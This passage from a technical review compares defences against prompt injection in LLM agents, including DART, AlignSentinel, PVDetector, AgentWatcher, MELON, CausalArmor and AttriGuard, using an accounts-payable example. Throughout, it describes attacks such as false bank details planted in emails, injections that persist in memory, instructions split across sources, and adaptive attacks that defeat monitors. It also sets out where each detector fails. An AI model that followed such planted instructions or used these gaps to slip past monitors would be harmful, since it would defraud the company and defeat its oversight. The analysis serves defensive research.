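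A live guard such as StepGuard can stop an action before the tool carries it out. According to *DriftNet*, StepGuard uses a 4-billion-parameter model to classify each action as safe or unsafe. DreamGuard tries to predict the harm an action would cause. Other defences test whether outside content caused the action by rerunning the agent with some of its input changed.

Live guards have an advantage with delayed actions because they check the harmful action whenever it comes, but they still need the right history. "Schedule a payment" is a normal request for the accounts-payable agent, and a guard that receives only the proposed payment can't connect it to an email the agent read 40 steps earlier. Giving the guard the whole history each time brings back the drawbacks of joining steps. A live guard also has less room for error than DriftNet in a partial hijack, because it has only one or two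 chances to stop the wrong actions.

There is no direct comparison between DriftNet and these guards. *DriftNet* notes that in another benchmark, leading language models reached an F1 of only 76.7% when judging whether whole trajectories were safe. That benchmark used different data and covered more kinds of harm, and its models were not trained on AgentDrift, so the gap between 76.7% and 98.3% is weak evidence about which approach is better.

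### Following the model's internal state

A probe can also connect steps if it measures how the model's internal state changes over the run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, built such a system, called DART. It records the hidden state after each new piece of context, such as a tool output or a message from the user. The change from one state to the next is

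δ_*i* = *h*_(*i*+1) − *h*_*i*.

DART compares changes from harmful and harmless runs to find a direction, *u*, that tends to separate them. It scores each change by how far it moves along that direction and adds up the scores:

*A*_*t*  =  Σ δ_*i* · *u*  =  (*h*_(*t*+1) − *h*₀) · *u*.

DART raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold, so several small movements can trigger it even if none would alone. As the right-hand side shows, the total depends only on where the state started and where it is now. If the state moves towards harm and then back, the total falls again, so DART has to detect a partial hijack while the total is near its peak.

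This system has the problem with adding scores described earlier. Harmless steps also move the state a little along *u*, and over a long run these movements can add up to more than the effect of an attack. To correct for this, DART removes from *u* the average direction of harmless changes and the main directions in which those changes vary. Wang and colleagues found that the average direction mostly tracked position in the run, which fits Kale and Vishwanath's finding that probes partly respond to how far a conversation has progressed.

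The correction made a large difference when attacks were sparse. In ASEval, a benchmark that plants harmful instructions in otherwise harmless runs, about a quarter of the context carried signs of the attack. Across six open models, the correction raised the detection rate from 7–40% to 60–85%, with no false alarms. In MT-AgentRisk, where the user spreads a harmful task over several requests and every request advances it, DART caught every attack, but its false-positive rate averaged 12% and reached 28% on one model. Those attacks come from the user, so ASEval is closer to the accounts-payable case.

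When DART raises an alarm, it adds a reminder to the agent's context that points to the highest-scoring piece, and the agent then reconsiders its next action. Wang and colleagues report that this reduced the attack success rate from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. DART had detected all the attacks on MT-AgentRisk, but a quarter of them still succeeded. Stopping the run would prevent more attacks, but it would also turn every false alarm into a failed task. The reminder points to only one piece of context, so if an instruction were split across several pieces, it would leave out the others.

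DART adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, which is fast enough to use before each payment. Wang and colleagues tested it only on models they ran themselves, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Like other probes, it doesn't work with a rented closed model, whereas DriftNet needs only the logs.

### Attacks that outlast the run

Neither DriftNet nor DART, as tested, covers an attack that begins in one run and takes effect in another. Suppose an email falsely claims that a supplier now requires payment within two days, and the agent saves this as a note. In a new run the next month, it reads the note and pays early. The second run contains no email from an outsider. The note is a short, plausible sentence from the company's own system, and the run's log shows an agent following its records, so a detector that checks either one could miss the attack.

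In the first run, saving a note about payment terms was probably a normal action. Someone can detect the attack only by connecting the note to the email and checking whether the supplier sent that email.

An attack can also persist outside a dedicated memory feature. Azarafrooz lists shared files, database rows and task queues among the possible places, often with no record of which message produced the stored value. The false term becomes harder to trace each time the agent summarises it or copies it elsewhere. For example, a claim in an email may reach a later run as an item in a monthly report.

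Three of Azarafrooz's 26 attacks are specifically about memory. With the adapted wording, the judge caught one of the three when it read each session alone and a different one when it read all the sessions joined. It caught all three when it read the selected messages. This is consistent with the idea that keeping a few unusual messages helps to connect sessions, but three cases are far too few to establish it. Messages are also selected by how unusual they are, and a false payment term in an ordinary supplier email may not be unusual.

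## Detectors that are told the agent's task and rules

A detector that reads only an email can't tell whether a request in it is part of the agent's task. Suppose an email asks an accounts-payable agent to send a list of unpaid invoices to an outside address. The request is part of the task if the clerk has asked the agent to help the company's auditors and the email comes from them, but it could be an attack if the clerk only asked whether the company had paid July's electricity bill.

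*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that an agent that refuses everything resists attacks but fails its user. A detector that blocked every outside instruction would also fail the user. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agent defences, most instructions in real third-party content are harmless and useful, such as a checkout page's request to log in first.

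An operator can tell a detector about the user's request, the agent's purpose or the company's rules. Each helps with different attacks.

| What the detector also receives | Accounts-payable example | What it can then recognise | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Did we pay July's electricity bill?" | An email asking for the list of unpaid invoices | Harmful actions that the request seems to cover |
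| The agent's permitted purpose | Processing supplier invoices | An email asking for a job advert | A payment to the wrong account |
| The company's written rules | No email can change a supplier's bank details | A notice giving new bank details | A trick that no rule covers |

### Adding the user's request

The two judges in Liu's study received the user's request along with each tool output. The table compares their detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate with those of Horizon-Labs, which reads only the tool output and was the best dedicated detector on both agent benchmarks.

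| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Knowing the request did not make up for the judges' lack of specialised training. But Liu did not run the same judges without the request, so the results don't show how much knowing the request helped. The Llama judge's AgentDojo result is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%, because a few high-scoring harmless outputs determine its threshold.

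The judges' prompt asks about unrequested actions or tasks, and this wording also affects which attacks they catch. The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of the injections in BIPIA's two code groups, but only 1% of the task-relevant ones, which change how the model answers the user's question. The user did ask for an answer, so a judge could reasonably reply "No" to Liu's prompt. Liu tried only one prompt, so it is unclear how many of these task-relevant attacks a broader question would catch.

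Liu also told the judges not to flag ordinary requests between people. This should reduce false alarms on everyday email, but a fraudster's polite notice of new bank details also looks like an ordinary request.

Liu ran one detector, the small classifier Sheltron, both with and without the user's request as input. Sheltron's makers don't document giving it the request.

| Measure | Without the request | With the request |
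|---|---|---|
| FPR on clean AgentDojo outputs | 10.6% | 26.0% |
| FPR on clean τ-bench outputs | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| τ-bench tasks blocked | 6.7% | 85.0% |
| Detection at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | 20.1% | 9.0% |
| Detection at 1% FPR, τ-bench | 95.2% | 65.4% |
| AUROC, AgentDojo | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The higher AUROC suggests that the request contained useful information, even though Sheltron performed worse at the strict threshold a company would need. Sheltron is also sensitive to other changes in its input. Labelling text as "other" instead of as a tool result raised its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 4.4% to 85.6%. Small classifiers may therefore still be able to learn to use the request, despite Sheltron's poor results with it.

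OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a released guardrail, reports much higher detection rates. The guardrail asks a language model to compare the user's goal with each tool call before it runs and with each output afterwards. With its default model, GPT-4.1 mini, it caught 98.6% of misaligned cases at a 1% false-positive rate and took about 1.5 seconds per check. OpenAI tested it on its own set of 1,000 synthetic examples, half of them misaligned. In one misaligned example, the user asks for a meeting and the agent also looks up bank accounts. This mismatch is easier to spot than a payment agent making the wrong payment.

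The choice of model matters even on this data. GPT-4.1 nano had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate.

### AlignSentinel: instructions that fit the task

Developers can also train a detector to compare outside text with the user's request. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, did this with a classifier that sorts tool outputs into three classes:

- misaligned, if the output contains an instruction that tries to override the user's task
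- aligned, if it contains an instruction consistent with that task
- non-instruction, if it only provides information

For example, a grammar tool might tell a writing assistant to simplify complex sentences. Many detectors would treat this as an attack because they look for any instruction, even one that helps with the editing the user asked for.

AlignSentinel uses a language model's attention weights. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights between tokens. For every pair of a token in the tool output and a token in the request, AlignSentinel collects the weight from every head in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this gives 1,024 numbers per pair, written here as *z*_*ij*. If the output has *m* tokens and the request has *n*, their average is

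*z̄* = (1 / *mn*) Σ_*i* Σ_*j* *z*_*ij*.

A small neural network turns this average into a probability for each class. This can work because misaligned instructions tend to have weaker attention links to the user's request. In a second version, which was generally more accurate, the network processes each pair before averaging, which preserves details that averaging first would lose.

Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to create tool outputs for 80 agents in eight fields, including coding, shopping and messaging. Each agent has about 400 outputs, half of them misaligned and the rest split evenly between the other two classes. In each field, they trained on eight agents and tested on the other two.

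With Qwen3-8B, the more accurate version missed about 2% of misaligned outputs and flagged about 1% of harmless ones. It did at least as well when trained on four fields and tested on the other four. PromptGuard 2 flagged none of the harmless outputs but missed 70% to 100% of the misaligned ones, depending on the field.

Most of AlignSentinel's advantage comes from the attention features, not from the separate class for aligned instructions. In the simpler version, using three classes instead of two reduced the average false-positive rate from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

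However, the benchmark is a weak test of whether the detector uses the request. Jia and colleagues also trained an ordinary text classifier on the same data, and it appears to have received only the tool outputs. It made almost no errors in four of the eight fields, though it missed 17% of misaligned outputs in two others. Many of the attacks must therefore be recognisable without the request. In one example, a user looks for shoe coupons, and the aligned output suggests applying them at checkout while the misaligned one proposes a resale scam.

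The benchmark pairs each request with harmless and malicious outputs. A stricter test would keep the output the same and change the request, as in the example of the unpaid invoices. Text-only detectors could not tell those two cases apart.

The false-alarm rate also varied more on another benchmark, OpenPromptInjection. The more accurate version flagged 0%, 2% or 6% of harmless inputs, depending on the language model, and missed at most 5% of attacks. If errors were independent, a 6% rate would give an accounts-payable run with 20 harmless outputs a 71% chance of at least one false alarm.

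AlignSentinel needs attention weights, which a company renting a closed model can't access. The company could instead run a separate open model to read the request and the tool output, because the correct labels in these tests don't depend on what an agent does next. Both models would then have to process that text.

### PVDetector: requests outside the agent's purpose

*PVDetector* compares a request with the agent's permitted purpose, which the developer sets out in the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). The main test agent may only answer questions about recipes. Its model received 30 pairs of requests, each with one forbidden request, such as a question about recycling, and one permitted request, such as how to make a cake.

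They recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of each request, at every layer. If *h*⁺ is the state for a forbidden request and *h*⁻ is the state for a permitted one, the mean difference at layer *l* over *N* pairs is

*v*_*l* = (1 / *N*) Σ_*i* (*h*⁺_(*i*,*l*) − *h*⁻_(*i*,*l*)).

This vector points from permitted requests towards forbidden ones. The detector scores a new request *x* by projecting its hidden state onto the vector:

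*s*_*l*(*x*) = *h*_*l*(*x*) · *v*_*l* / ‖*v*_*l*‖.

For example, suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 2) for permitted requests and (4, 6) for forbidden ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. The permitted average scores (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 2.2, and the forbidden average scores 7.2. A forbidden request disguised by an injection might have the state (3, 5) and score 5.8, so a threshold of 4 would still catch it. The developers observed this pattern in real hidden states, where attack wording lowered the scores of forbidden requests but left them above those of permitted ones.

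PVDetector uses the layers that separate the two kinds of request at least as well as the final layer. It combines their scores and flags the request if the combined score exceeds a threshold θ. The developers set θ so that the detector flags at most 1% of a sample of permitted requests.

Across three models and five attack methods, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of attacks on the recipe agent. It flagged 0.3% to 2.7% of permitted requests, so the threshold did not always keep false alarms below 1% on new data. The false-alarm rate was 3.7% for a factory agent that could read production data but not change it. Each check took about 0.11 seconds.

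These tests leave out borderline requests. The developers kept a forbidden request only if the agent refused it before any attack wording was added, and a permitted request only if the agent accepted it. The agent's model had therefore already classified every request correctly, which makes detection easier for PVDetector.

The permitted and forbidden requests in the main test also came from different sources, so the vector could partly reflect differences in style. Those differences can't explain all of PVDetector's success, because it still missed no attacks on the factory agent, for which one language model wrote both kinds of request.

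A vector made for one agent did not always work for another. Swapping the vectors of the recipe agent and a trip-planning agent gave an average miss rate of 3.6%, but the rate reached 27% for one type of attack on one model. A company would therefore need to write pairs for each agent.

The reported results may not carry over to injections in tool outputs. They cover users who ask an agent for something outside its purpose, whereas the accounts-payable agent gets a permitted request from the clerk and then reads text written by an outsider. The agent's hidden state reflects the request, the outsider's text and everything else in the run, and PVDetector's short pairs contain no such mixture.

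Even if the method did carry over, PVDetector would be unlikely to flag a payment to a fraudster, because paying invoices is part of the agent's purpose. It could be more useful against an emailed request for the agent to write a job advert. Like other methods that use hidden states, it needs access to the model's internals.

### Checking text against written rules

A written rule can cover details that the clerk's request and the agent's general purpose leave out. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses attention weights to find the outside text that most influenced the agent's action. A small language model then reads that text along with the action, the user's task and a set of rules, and returns a verdict and a brief reason.

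On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 73% to 71%. Results were similar when the monitor read all the outside text, so selecting passages wasn't essential on this benchmark. But AgentDojo's attacks are explicit orders, and subtler wording might be harder for the monitor to detect.

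The rules can also cause false alarms. When a language model used training examples to write ten rules describing attacks, the agent completed 65% of AgentDojo's tasks. With five rules about what counts as an injection and five about what doesn't, it completed 71%. The difference is only about six of the benchmark's 97 tasks, but it suggests that a company should write down which outside instructions are acceptable as well as which aren't.

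One of AgentWatcher's standard rules says that benign instructions necessary for the task are not injections, but the monitor still has to work out which instructions are benign. On AgentDyn, which contains many helpful instructions, AgentWatcher stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks. The AgentWatcher paper reports that it was difficult to avoid losing some completed tasks because helpful and malicious instructions can be so similar.

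Checks took 8.2 seconds on average, so the developers suggest running the monitor only before risky actions. The accounts-payable agent could search the mailbox without a check but would need one before scheduling a payment or changing a supplier's record.

### "Do what the email asks"

Suppose a supplier's email asks the company to resend a payment confirmation, update a contact's phone number and use a new bank account. A clerk tells the agent to do what the email asks. A detector that compares the email with the clerk's request finds no conflict, because the clerk has approved the instructions without listing them.

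Users often leave some decisions to the agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's 60 user tasks by what they leave open, and classifies only 18 as fully specified.

For such cases, AgentWatcher suggests that if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor should treat instructions in that email as harmless. This would prevent false alarms, but it would also give a fraudster a reason to impersonate Alice or take over her account. The detector would need evidence from the mail system about who sent the message. Even a genuine email could quote someone else's instructions.

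Blocking all outside instructions would stop the agent from doing what the clerk asked. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested this problem with agents that work in a computer terminal. They removed necessary information from each user's request and put it where the agent would probably look, such as in a file. Next to it, they put a harmless, unrelated instruction. The agent had to use the information and ignore the unrelated instruction.

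They also tested six defences against prompt injection. The table shows results for two of them on GPT-5.4 mini.

| Defence | Unrelated instructions carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 36% |
| SIC, which removes or rewrites instructions | 3% | 1% |
| Task Shield, which compares instructions with the user's task | 7% | 33% |

SIC blocked the unrelated instructions but also removed information the agent needed. Task Shield avoided most of that damage on GPT-5.4 mini but did not do as well on the other two models tested. Mavali and colleagues attribute this to Task Shield's use of the agent's own model as the judge, which works only if that model can distinguish useful instructions from irrelevant ones.

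The company's rules can limit what the clerk can delegate. If a rule forbids changing bank details based on an email, the detector can let the agent resend the payment confirmation but flag the new account, even though the clerk told the agent to follow the email. The rule should also cover the phone number, because a fraudster who changes it could later answer the call meant to confirm the new account.

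### An injection that changes one detail

A false account number on an invoice is a different problem because the injection appears to help with the task. The agent pays the named supplier's invoice for the right amount, as the clerk requested, but the money goes to the wrong account.

The detectors in this section would have difficulty recognising this attack. OpenAI's guardrail is designed not to flag related actions that help achieve the user's goal, and paying the invoice appears to be one. AlignSentinel would probably classify the invoice as aligned or as information only. PVDetector looks for requests outside the agent's purpose, and this payment is within it.

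Mavali and colleagues found that agents also have more trouble rejecting instructions that seem to fit the task. The open model MiniMax M2.7 ignored 88% of the extra instructions when they were unrelated to the task, but only 50% when the researchers tailored them to it. Those instructions were harmless additions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would accept a false account number.

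If the clerk's request includes the correct account number, a detector can compare it with the one in the payment. But most requests won't include such details, because looking them up is part of the agent's job.

A rule could instead require the account to match the supplier's record, but the detector would need that record in its input. By default, AgentWatcher selects three passages of about 210 tokens each, and these might not include the record. If the agent never looked up the record, it wouldn't be in the run, and the operator would have to supply it. Once both account numbers are available, ordinary software can compare them exactly, without a language model's judgement or a threshold.

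Some altered details have no record to check them against. In an example from *AgentWatcher*, an attacker gets an agent to add a phishing advert to an email the user wanted to send. The recipient is correct, so checking the address would not reveal the attack. A rule against promotional instructions in outside text could help a monitor catch it.

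## Testing whether outside content caused an action

An agent that adds a planted advert to a user's email would not have done so without reading the planted text. A detector can test for this by changing what the agent reads and checking whether it still proposes the same action. The wording of the planted text then matters less, because the detector is testing what caused the action.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from asking what outside data contains to asking why the agent acts. In one of the paper's examples, a notice worded like company procedure presents sending all Slack messages to an outside website as a routine step after a new colleague joins. The notice has no override phrase, and it got past PromptArmor, the prompted detector described earlier. But if the user only asked the agent to add the colleague to some channels, the agent has no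 reason to send the messages anywhere unless it has read the notice.

Three published methods run the test in different ways.

| Method | What it changes | Sign of an attack | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Hides the user's request | The agent still makes the same tool call | Stops the run |
| CausalArmor | Removes the request and each tool output in turn | A tool output supports the action more than the request does | Cleans that output and lets the agent choose again |
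| AttriGuard | Rewrites tool outputs so that they sound less like instructions | The agent no longer makes the same tool call | Blocks the call and lets the agent continue |

### Hiding the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends much less on what the user asked for. At each step, their method works as follows:

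1. The agent proposes its next tool calls, and MELON holds them back.
2. MELON builds a second context. It puts all the tool outputs so far into one text, drops the agent's earlier actions and reasoning, and replaces the user's request with a neutral task, which is to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it.
3. The same model responds to this second context. If there is no injection, it should only write a summary. If there is one, it tends to make the attacker's tool calls.
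4. MELON stores those calls for the rest of the run. The original agent may finish some of the user's work before it turns to the injection, so matching calls can come several steps apart.
5. MELON turns each held-back call and each stored call into an embedding and measures their similarity. If any pair scores above 0.8, it stops the run.

Some details don't count in the comparison. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, and for payments, only the recipient and amount.

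MELON has trouble with tasks in which outside content should determine the action. With GPT-4o, it raised a false alarm on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill contains a request to transfer money to a stated account. The masked agent follows that request too, so the two runs' calls match. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine are real security risks, because the user has told the agent to carry out unverified instructions. That is a fair warning, but the accounts-payable agent's whole job is to pay bills, and MELON could stop it at any genuine invoice that contains a payment request.

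MELON also compares only tool calls, so it misses harm done through a written answer. Of 66 attacks that evaded it, 73% achieved their goal through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. If a clerk asks which invoices to pay first, a planted note could change the answer, and the clerk, not the agent, would then make the payments. CausalArmor and AttriGuard have the same limit. None of the three would have checked the wrong answers that attackers wanted in Pai's first study of camouflaged injections.

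The full title of *MELON* describes the defence as "provable", but the proof covers a version that averages many masked runs, each with a different neutral task. Its error bound shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, but only if the average similarity falls on the correct side of the threshold for both attacks and harmless actions. The bound also assumes that errors are independent across runs, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time. The main experiments used a single masked run per step, so the bound is of little use for judging their results.

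### Measuring the influence of each text

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message or making a payment. It saves time by letting searches and other reads run unchecked.

When the agent proposes a privileged action *Y*, CausalArmor estimates how much each part of the context *C*_*t* supports it. The parts are the user's request *U* and the untrusted spans *S*, each of which is one tool output. The influence of a part *X* is

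Δ_*X*(*Y*; *C*_*t*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*_*t*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C*_*t* ∖ *X*),

where *P* is the probability that a model gives to the exact text of the action and *C*_*t* ∖ *X* is the context with *X* removed. Longer actions have lower probabilities, so CausalArmor divides by the number of tokens in the action:

Δ̄_*X*(*Y*) = Δ_*X*(*Y*) / |*Y*|.

It flags every span for which

Δ̄_*S* > Δ̄_*U* − τ.

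At the default setting, τ = 0, the test flags any tool output that supports the action more than the user's request does. Raising τ makes it flag more outputs.

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to pay the week's invoices, and a planted email asks for a list of unpaid invoices. The table shows the calculation for two proposed actions of 20 tokens each. All the numbers are invented.

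| Text removed | Log-probability of emailing the list | Influence per token | Log-probability of paying an invoice | Influence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | – | −8 | – |
| Clerk's request | −12 | 0.1 | −20 | 0.6 |
| Planted email | −50 | 2.0 | −8 | 0.0 |
| Supplier's record | −10 | 0.0 | −44 | 1.8 |

For the first action, removing the email lowers the log-probability by 40, or 2.0 per token, while removing the request lowers it by only 0.1 per token, so CausalArmor flags the email. A second language model then removes instructions from the email while trying to keep facts relevant to the clerk's request. CausalArmor also replaces the agent's reasoning after the email with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again.

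Commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, so CausalArmor gets them from a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. It scores the full context and all the reduced versions in one batch.

### Legitimate values that look like attacks

The second action in the table is an ordinary payment, but CausalArmor flags it too. The agent took the account number from the supplier's record, and a model can't predict the number without that record, so the record has far more influence on the action than the clerk's request does.

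In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 pairs of cases to test this problem. In both cases of each pair, the user authorised the same action with the same details, but a necessary value, such as an account number, came from the user in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other. The code for the part of CausalArmor they tested was not available, so they rebuilt the scoring method from its published description and ran it with two models.

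Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with both models. At τ = 0, the decision changed from allow to flag in 20 pairs with Llama and 18 with Gemma. Unauthorised versions of the actions, such as a transfer to a different person, looked more suspicious on average than the authorised ones, so the score does contain information about attacks. But moving a legitimate value changed the score about twice as much, on average, as making the action unauthorised.

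A different threshold doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example, setting τ to −1.5 would let the payment through and still flag the email. In the experiment, a threshold strict enough to flag none of the authorised actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 with Gemma. Ahad and colleagues constructed these cases and chose the unauthorised actions themselves, so the figures don't estimate how often agents would go wrong in real use. In separate harmless benchmark tasks, though, the user's request was the dominant influence in 75% of the relevant decisions when the user had supplied the value, but in only 17% when a tool had supplied it.

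These false alarms do less damage in CausalArmor than in a system that blocks the action. If the cleaning step leaves the account number in place, the agent can propose the same payment again, and the company loses only some time. An operator might avoid some false alarms by treating its own supplier records as trusted, but it couldn't do the same for invoices.

### Influence divided among fragments

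CausalArmor removes one tool output at a time, so it can miss an attack whose influence comes from several. If two fragments are both necessary, removing either one should make the action much less likely, so both can get high scores. But if either would be enough, removing one changes little because the other remains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing either of two similar emails lowers the action's log-probability from −10 to −11. Each email then scores 0.05 per token, less than the 0.1 for the clerk's request, so CausalArmor flags neither.

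Kim and colleagues reply that natural-language attacks have a "causal bottleneck". They argue that even if an attacker spreads the preparation over several messages, some passage has to turn it into a request for a specific action, and that passage will have a high score. They concede that an ideal attacker could spread the influence too thinly for the test to detect, and suggest that future versions could remove groups of passages together.

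Their case study provides little support for this reply. It lists three AgentDojo attacks, in which the attacker wants personal data, a bank transfer and a set of phishing emails, respectively. The agent needs several tool calls to carry out some of them, but each instruction arrives whole rather than divided among several sources. CausalArmor remains untested on divided instructions like those in Lee and colleagues' study.

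### Reasoning already affected by an injection

Cleaning an email may come too late if the agent has already accepted its claims. In *CausalArmor*'s second case study, a banking agent reads a landlord's notice about a rent increase. The notice falsely claims that the agent must make a transfer to see the full notice. The cleaning step removes this claim, but the agent's earlier reasoning still refers to it, and the agent makes the transfer. In a second run, CausalArmor replaces that reasoning with a placeholder, and the agent goes back to updating the rent.

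That comparison involves only one task, but a broader experiment supports the same conclusion. Across all the models and attacks tested on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 0.29% of the time with the placeholder and 1.75% without it. The share of harmless tasks completed hardly changed (75.1% and 74.6%).

The evidence covers attacks that CausalArmor has already flagged. CausalArmor measures influence with the agent's earlier reasoning still in the context. If the agent has restated an email's request in that reasoning, removing the email may barely affect the next action, because the restatement remains. CausalArmor would then flag nothing and never reach the step that hides the reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

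### Weakening the outside content

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls. A language model rewrites the latest tool outputs, turning structured data into prose and direct orders into reported statements. "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. Names, amounts and other facts stay in.
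2. The agent's model chooses its action again, using the rewritten outputs. The user's request and the agent's earlier actions stay the same, so that the two runs don't drift apart for unrelated reasons.
3. If the second run doesn't call the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it makes an identical call, AttriGuard lets the call through. If only the details differ, another language model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task.
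4. When AttriGuard blocks a call, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and carries on.

The agent still works from the original text. When He and colleagues made GPT-4.1 mini work only from the rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal design. Weaker rewriting, which turned structured data into prose but didn't reword the instructions, let 12.2% of attacks succeed.

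AttriGuard's rewriting preserves facts, so it is unlikely to catch a false account number. The agent would pay the same account in both runs, so the payment would go ahead. The other two methods also have trouble separating honest invoices from false ones. MELON may stop both kinds if they ask for payment and let both through if they only list an account. CausalArmor may flag both kinds, but its cleaning step is supposed to keep facts, including the account number.

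AttriGuard is not meant to stop attacks that do harm through text alone. It is also not meant to stop attacks where the user lets outside content fully determine the action or detail that the attacker wants to control, such as when the user asks the agent to complete every item on an editable to-do list. For these reasons, He and colleagues removed 4 of AgentDojo's user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases.

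AttriGuard also replays the agent's earlier reasoning word for word. If an injection has already affected that reasoning, its influence can carry over into the run that is supposed to weaken it. MELON avoids this by dropping the reasoning from its masked run.

### Results and costs on AgentDojo

The table gives each method's results from its own paper, before and after adding the defence. The attack figures are averages over each paper's attack templates. These templates differ between papers, so small gaps between methods mean little.

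| Method and agent model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Time compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 69.1% → 58.8% | Not measured |
| MELON, Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% | 54.7% → 46.3% | Not measured |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% → 0.5% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 43.8% → 52.7% | 1.30 times |
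| CausalArmor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.2% → 0.2% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 83.8% → 83.5% | 1.27 times |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 90.0% → 87.7% | 1.22 times |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0.0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 42.7% → 52.3% | 2.8 times |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0.0% | 59.8% → 54.4% | 47.7% → 48.0% | 2.9 times |

All three methods stopped nearly all of these fixed attacks. MELON reduced task completion the most, partly because it ends the run when it detects an attack. Kim and colleagues say CausalArmor keeps performance close to an undefended agent's, but with the two stronger models it lost six or seven percentage points on harmless tasks. One possible reason for AttriGuard's gain on Gemini is an extra instruction in the agent's prompt about grouping tool calls. The gain can't come from stopping attacks, since there were none in that test.

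AttriGuard was timed during attacks, whereas CausalArmor was timed without them. AttriGuard raised the average time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds on Llama. On Llama, it also raised the agent's input from about 22,800 to 45,400 tokens per task, not counting the tokens used for rewriting and judging. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, and therefore the cost of using a commercial model. Kim and colleagues found that tasks took 2.2 times as long with MELON on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

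CausalArmor is faster because it runs the cleaning step only after a flag. But the company has to run the scoring model, and the experiments used a machine with eight data-centre GPUs. An accounts-payable agent takes many of its payment details from tool outputs, so it could trigger cleaning much more often than AgentDojo's tasks do.

AttriGuard's own developers, He and colleagues, also tested it and MELON on 61 AgentDojo cases against an automated attacker that knew the defence and had up to 200 attempts per case. On Gemini, attacks succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON and 7% against AttriGuard. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. AttriGuard allowed the visit because an agent could plausibly make it as part of its research.

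Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard independently and got less clear results. In a test of matched actions, AttriGuard blocked 47% of authorised calls and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its final judge was stricter with unauthorised calls, but 57.5% of them never reached it because AttriGuard allowed them once the rewritten run produced the same call.

AttriGuard did better when agents worked through 14 whole tasks, with five runs for each condition. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 runs. But in the nine runs where it blocked an authorised action, the user never got the intended result. In the version tested, a block could also cause AttriGuard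 to skip its next check, and 18 of 168 privileged calls ran unchecked for this reason.

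## Limits on actions that hold when detection fails

Every method described so far has to recognise an attack by its wording, its fit with the task or its effect on the agent's choices. A company can also restrict what the agent can do, so that an injection nobody notices can't make it send money to the wrong account.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, recommends concentrating on safeguards of this kind. David C thinks it very possible that developers will never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. The post compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". David C advises developers to treat injection as a permanent risk, constrain the system's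 actions with ordinary software, and perhaps avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof, and it doesn't cover the software around them. An invoice may always be able to mislead the model, but a payment tool that accepts only registered accounts will still reject any other account.

### Dangerous combinations of capabilities

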